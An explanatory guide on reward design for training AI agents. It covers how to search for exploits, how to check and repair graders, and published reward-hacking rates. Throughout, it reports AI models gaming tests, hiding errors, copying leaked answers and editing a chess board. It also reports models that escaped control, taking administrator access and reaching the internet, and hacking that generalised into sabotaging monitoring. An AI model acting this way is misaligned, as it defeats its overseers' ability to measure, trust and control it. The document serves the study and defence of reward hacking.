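- If the score is the outcome itself, such as measured running time, use a linear reward with a steep slope. Add a high cap if a recording error could produce an enormous value.
- If an exact check covers everything the designer wants, reward a pass and nothing else, as long as the model already passes sometimes. If it almost never does, add partial credit and look for ways to collect it without making progress.
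- If the check covers only part of what matters, reward a pass for that part and use a separate score for the rest. Limit the second score so that a model can't make up for a failed check by sounding impressive.
- If the score comes from a reward model, start with a saturating reward and a penalty for leaving the reference model. Have people, or a model that played no part in training, compare saved versions, and stop when the answers get worse even if the score is still rising. Extra reward models help most when they learn from different data.
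- If nobody can score the outcome reliably and one bad action could be disastrous, choose only among actions that people already trust, and have a person approve anything outside that set.

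## Search for unanticipated actions before relying on a reward function

Matching a reward to its measurement is easy if the engineer knows every way the measurement can go wrong. Usually they know only a few. They can look for others before training starts:

1. Write down a good behaviour that the model can already manage, and the reward it earns.
2. Ask what else could earn at least that much.
3. Have an optimiser search for such behaviour.
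4. Score whatever it finds by a separate measure of the true outcome.
5. Fix the reward, and repeat the search as the agent grows more capable.

Steps 1 and 2 apply Carroll's worst-case calculation to a real grader, with the good behaviour as the known action. An engineer can't check every possible action, so a search has to replace the calculation.

### What honest work earns

The figure in step 1 should be what the model itself can earn honestly, because that is all it gives up by cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training teams of AI agents in 147 environments, each a set of tasks with tools and an automatic grader. In one environment, the agents had to write a program that runs other programs. Printing an error message for every input scored 28.74, and 53 of 225 attempts ended at exactly that score. The best honest attempt scored about 38, but a team that could honestly score only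 20 still had a reason to print errors.

Honest work can also earn less than the designer thinks, because graders sometimes reject it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard programming tasks, in which the graders for at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks rejected correct solutions. On such a task, honest work may earn nothing, and then any exploit with some chance of success has a higher expected reward. The bonus of 10 failed the consulting client for the same reason. To guard against this, Xiaomi's developers run a task's known solution eight times, if it has one, and keep the task only if the results are stable (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026).

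### What else could earn as much

For step 2, the easiest candidates to try are an empty answer, the same answer every time, and a random guess. The *Avalon-M1* developers now check that empty and constant answers receive about zero reward. The table shows some of the behaviour that prompted this caution.

| Task | Cheap behaviour | Its score | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a compiler | Store the right outputs for the public test programs | 1,247 | 289 (best honest attempt) |
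| Write a graphics driver | Reject every program it receives | About 0.6 | 0.37 (best honest attempt) |
| Tell valid cryptographic data from invalid | Flip a coin | About 12,200, in a simulation | 1,500 (a partial reference solution) |
| Find the ingredients of a molecule | Name the molecule itself | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.59 (average honest wrong answers) |

### Searching for exploits

Nobody would think of every entry in such a list, so step 3 uses an optimiser. Xiaomi's developers built a "hack agent", gave it examples of exploits from early experiments, and ran it on their training environments. It found many exploits that they had never seen in training and that their cleanup had missed. They kept fixing these and rerunning the agent until it couldn't find a working exploit in any environment.

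A learned reward model needs a different kind of search because its flaws appear in the outputs it scores highly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to earn high scores and a second to detect the first model's exploits. A penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour keeps the first model from succeeding with gibberish.

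Waiting for hacks to appear in a trial run is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

The searcher's ability also matters. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for program changes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks without solving the tasks, and it succeeded on 22.4 per cent of them. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs. The searches and the checks on them cost about $14 in model fees, so an engineer can afford to use the strongest searcher available, ideally one at least as capable as the trained model will be.

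### Checking the finds

An unexpected action that earns a high reward may be a good one that nobody foresaw, so the reward alone doesn't prove that something is wrong. When Rajan hid the known fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31 per cent of the model's "exploits" that passed the tests turned out to be that fix. Rajan therefore runs each change and the known fix on the same inputs, and counts the change as an exploit only if the results differ.

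A difference in behaviour may still be harmless. Rajan applied the check to 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the known fix on cases that the task described. A reviewing model judged 60 of the 169 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. By that count, about 7 per cent of the 873 solutions were wrong despite passing their tests. No person checked the model's labels, and reviews by two other models gave figures from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent.

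NIST, the American standards agency, defines cheating in evaluations by what the evaluator intended, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew it was cheating. The engineer therefore doesn't have to determine what the model knew.

The separate measure should stay out of the reward. Wells Fargo's rate of funded accounts became unreliable once employees' pay depended on it, and a hidden test can also become unreliable if the agent is rewarded for passing it.

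Capping the reward makes exploits harder to spot. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found many hacks by reading the runs with unusually high scores, but this didn't work on tasks with scores capped at 1 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). An engineer who caps the reward should therefore also record the uncapped score.

### From simulated boats to language models

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses its purpose. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls some early examples that DeepMind's researchers collected. A simulated boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a robot claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball. Forgepoint Capital's *margin of safety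 63 reward hacking and the limits of targeted detection* adds a Tetris player that paused the game forever when it was about to lose, and simulated creatures that were meant to run but grew tall and fell over, which briefly made them very fast.

These systems had no notion of what their designers wanted, but METR found that OpenAI's o3 often did. The model hacked the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because there it could see the whole scoring function. On one of the research tasks it hacked in every run. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. When asked to use only methods the designer likely intended, it still planned a hack in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 without the request. METR's tests gave o3 no reward,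 so METR interprets the hacking as a habit from training.

Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025) suggests that such habits spread. In Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed worked better, though later research found gaps in that remedy. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also reports that training on fairly harmless hacks led to hacks that required serious harm. An overlooked exploit can therefore do the designer far more damage than a bad score on one task, and Carroll's model of a single job doesn't include that damage.

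### Rates in 2026

Published rates of cheating vary widely. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program too strong for them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on coding problems with no honest solution. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 25 scenarios to test how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker's highest and lowest figures, given below, are from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

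| Test | Model | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinnable chess | o3 | 88% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Ordinary tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

In the chess and impossible coding tests, honest work earns nothing, so the worst-case calculation would predict frequent hacking. But the calculation can't explain why models differ on the same ordinary tasks. On the impossible coding problems, a prompt against hacking lowered the hacking rate to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

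Capability doesn't reliably explain the differences either. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally hacked more, though one developer's models were an exception in each. Rogero also cites *SpecBench*, which found the opposite trend. An engineer should therefore repeat the search for each new model instead of assuming that the problem will grow or shrink.

In ordinary training, agents most often exploit a coding task by finding an existing answer. During their run, the *Avalon-M1* developers made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments and found that 60 environments returned some form of the answer to the agents. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered existing solutions from a project's history or from leftover copies. Finding existing answers also inflates test results. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts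 by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successes as having retrieved a known solution.

### Faults of shape and faults of measurement

A linear reward prevents only some of these exploits. To identify them, the designer can calculate what each exploit would earn if the reward were linear in the same measured outcome. If the exploit would gain nothing, or earn less than honest work, the problem is that the current reward is nonlinear. If it would still earn more than honest work, the reward is based on the wrong measure.

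In the cryptographic task, a coin flip earned 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 because the grader multiplied the fraction of valid items that a program accepted by the fraction of invalid items that it rejected. A program that accepts 90 per cent of valid items and rejects 20 per cent of invalid ones does better than chance, but it would earn only 0.18. For tasks like this, the developers now add the two fractions and subtract 1, which is an affine reward. The coin flip then earns 0 and the other program earns 0.1.

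If the penalty for losing at Tetris arrives only when the game ends, the player avoids it by pausing the game indefinitely. A reward proportional to the lines cleared, with no penalty for losing, would give the player no reason to pause.

Sometimes a problem that seems to come from the shape of a reward function actually comes from what it measures. Xiaomi's developers noticed that models rewarded only for passing tests increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added code that nobody had asked for. A pass mark ignores everything beyond a pass, but rewarding each test passed would encourage the same tricks, because no test measured whether the code was easy to maintain. Having another model compare the passing solutions helped because it measured something the tests didn't.

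| Exploit | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Riding in circles to collect progress bonuses | Shape | Deduct as much for moving away |
| Pausing to avoid a loss | Shape | Reward lines cleared, without a penalty for losing |
| Guessing at random when the grader multiplies two pass rates | Shape | Add the rates instead |
| Giving one answer to every question | Measurement | Balance the questions |
| Growing tall and falling over | Measurement | Measure sustained movement |
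| Copying a leaked answer or altering the grader | Measurement | Keep both out of the agent's reach |
| Editing the board in an unwinnable chess game | Measurement, made worse by a threshold | Protect the board and use winnable games |
| Hiding errors to pass tests | Measurement | Judge the quality of the code separately |

Most of what developers found in 2026 was faulty measurement. The graphics driver that rejected everything exploited even a linear reward, the number of cases passed, because rejection was the expected result in 93 per cent of the visible cases of one kind.

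### When the search finds nothing

A search covers only the actions it tries, whereas Carroll's guarantee covers every action the agent might have. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no exploit, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a search of that size would miss an exploit that rare 5 per cent of the time. Xiaomi's training run made about 25,000 attempts per step, so an exploit at that rate would occur about 75 times per step, and training would reinforce it.

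Rajan's three searches with Sonnet 5.5 broke 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks. Together they broke 35, so each search missed at least six tasks that another broke. Methods for estimating the rate of rare exploits aren't much help yet. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, one method underestimated the rate by orders of magnitude early in training.

An engineer can test the search by planting exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to add exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty. A search that misses many of them is probably missing accidental ones too. Finding them all is weaker evidence that the search is thorough, since planted exploits may be easier to find than accidental ones.

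The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In one experiment, METR told o3 that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. But METR concedes that the story was obviously contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Suspicion can also encourage cheating. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers. It found them twice and failed 16 times. Logs from ordinary use are therefore useful alongside staged tests.

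### When closing one route opens another

After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed later fixes from the project histories in one environment, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet instead in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts averaged a score of 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. The developers then had to restrict which sites each task could reach.

In a more serious case, Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

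Repairing graders can still greatly reduce hacking. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repairs graders, then tests them against stronger agents that played no part in the repair. Rajan reports that the repairs lowered the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on one benchmark from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

But a bad repair can make things worse. Rajan had a model write new tests to block exploits, and 61.9 per cent of these tests also rejected the known correct fix. Adding such a test would leave honest work with no reward and make every remaining exploit more attractive. Another model, acting as judge, declared seven tasks repaired when only one was. So after each repair, the engineer should return to step 1 and rerun the known good behaviour.

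METR recommends repairing the grader rather than punishing the model for hacks that a monitor catches, because punishment also rewards hacks that the monitor can't see. Xiaomi's developers both repair the grader and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. They report that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout training, but the figure would be just as low if the model had learned to hide its hacks from the grader.
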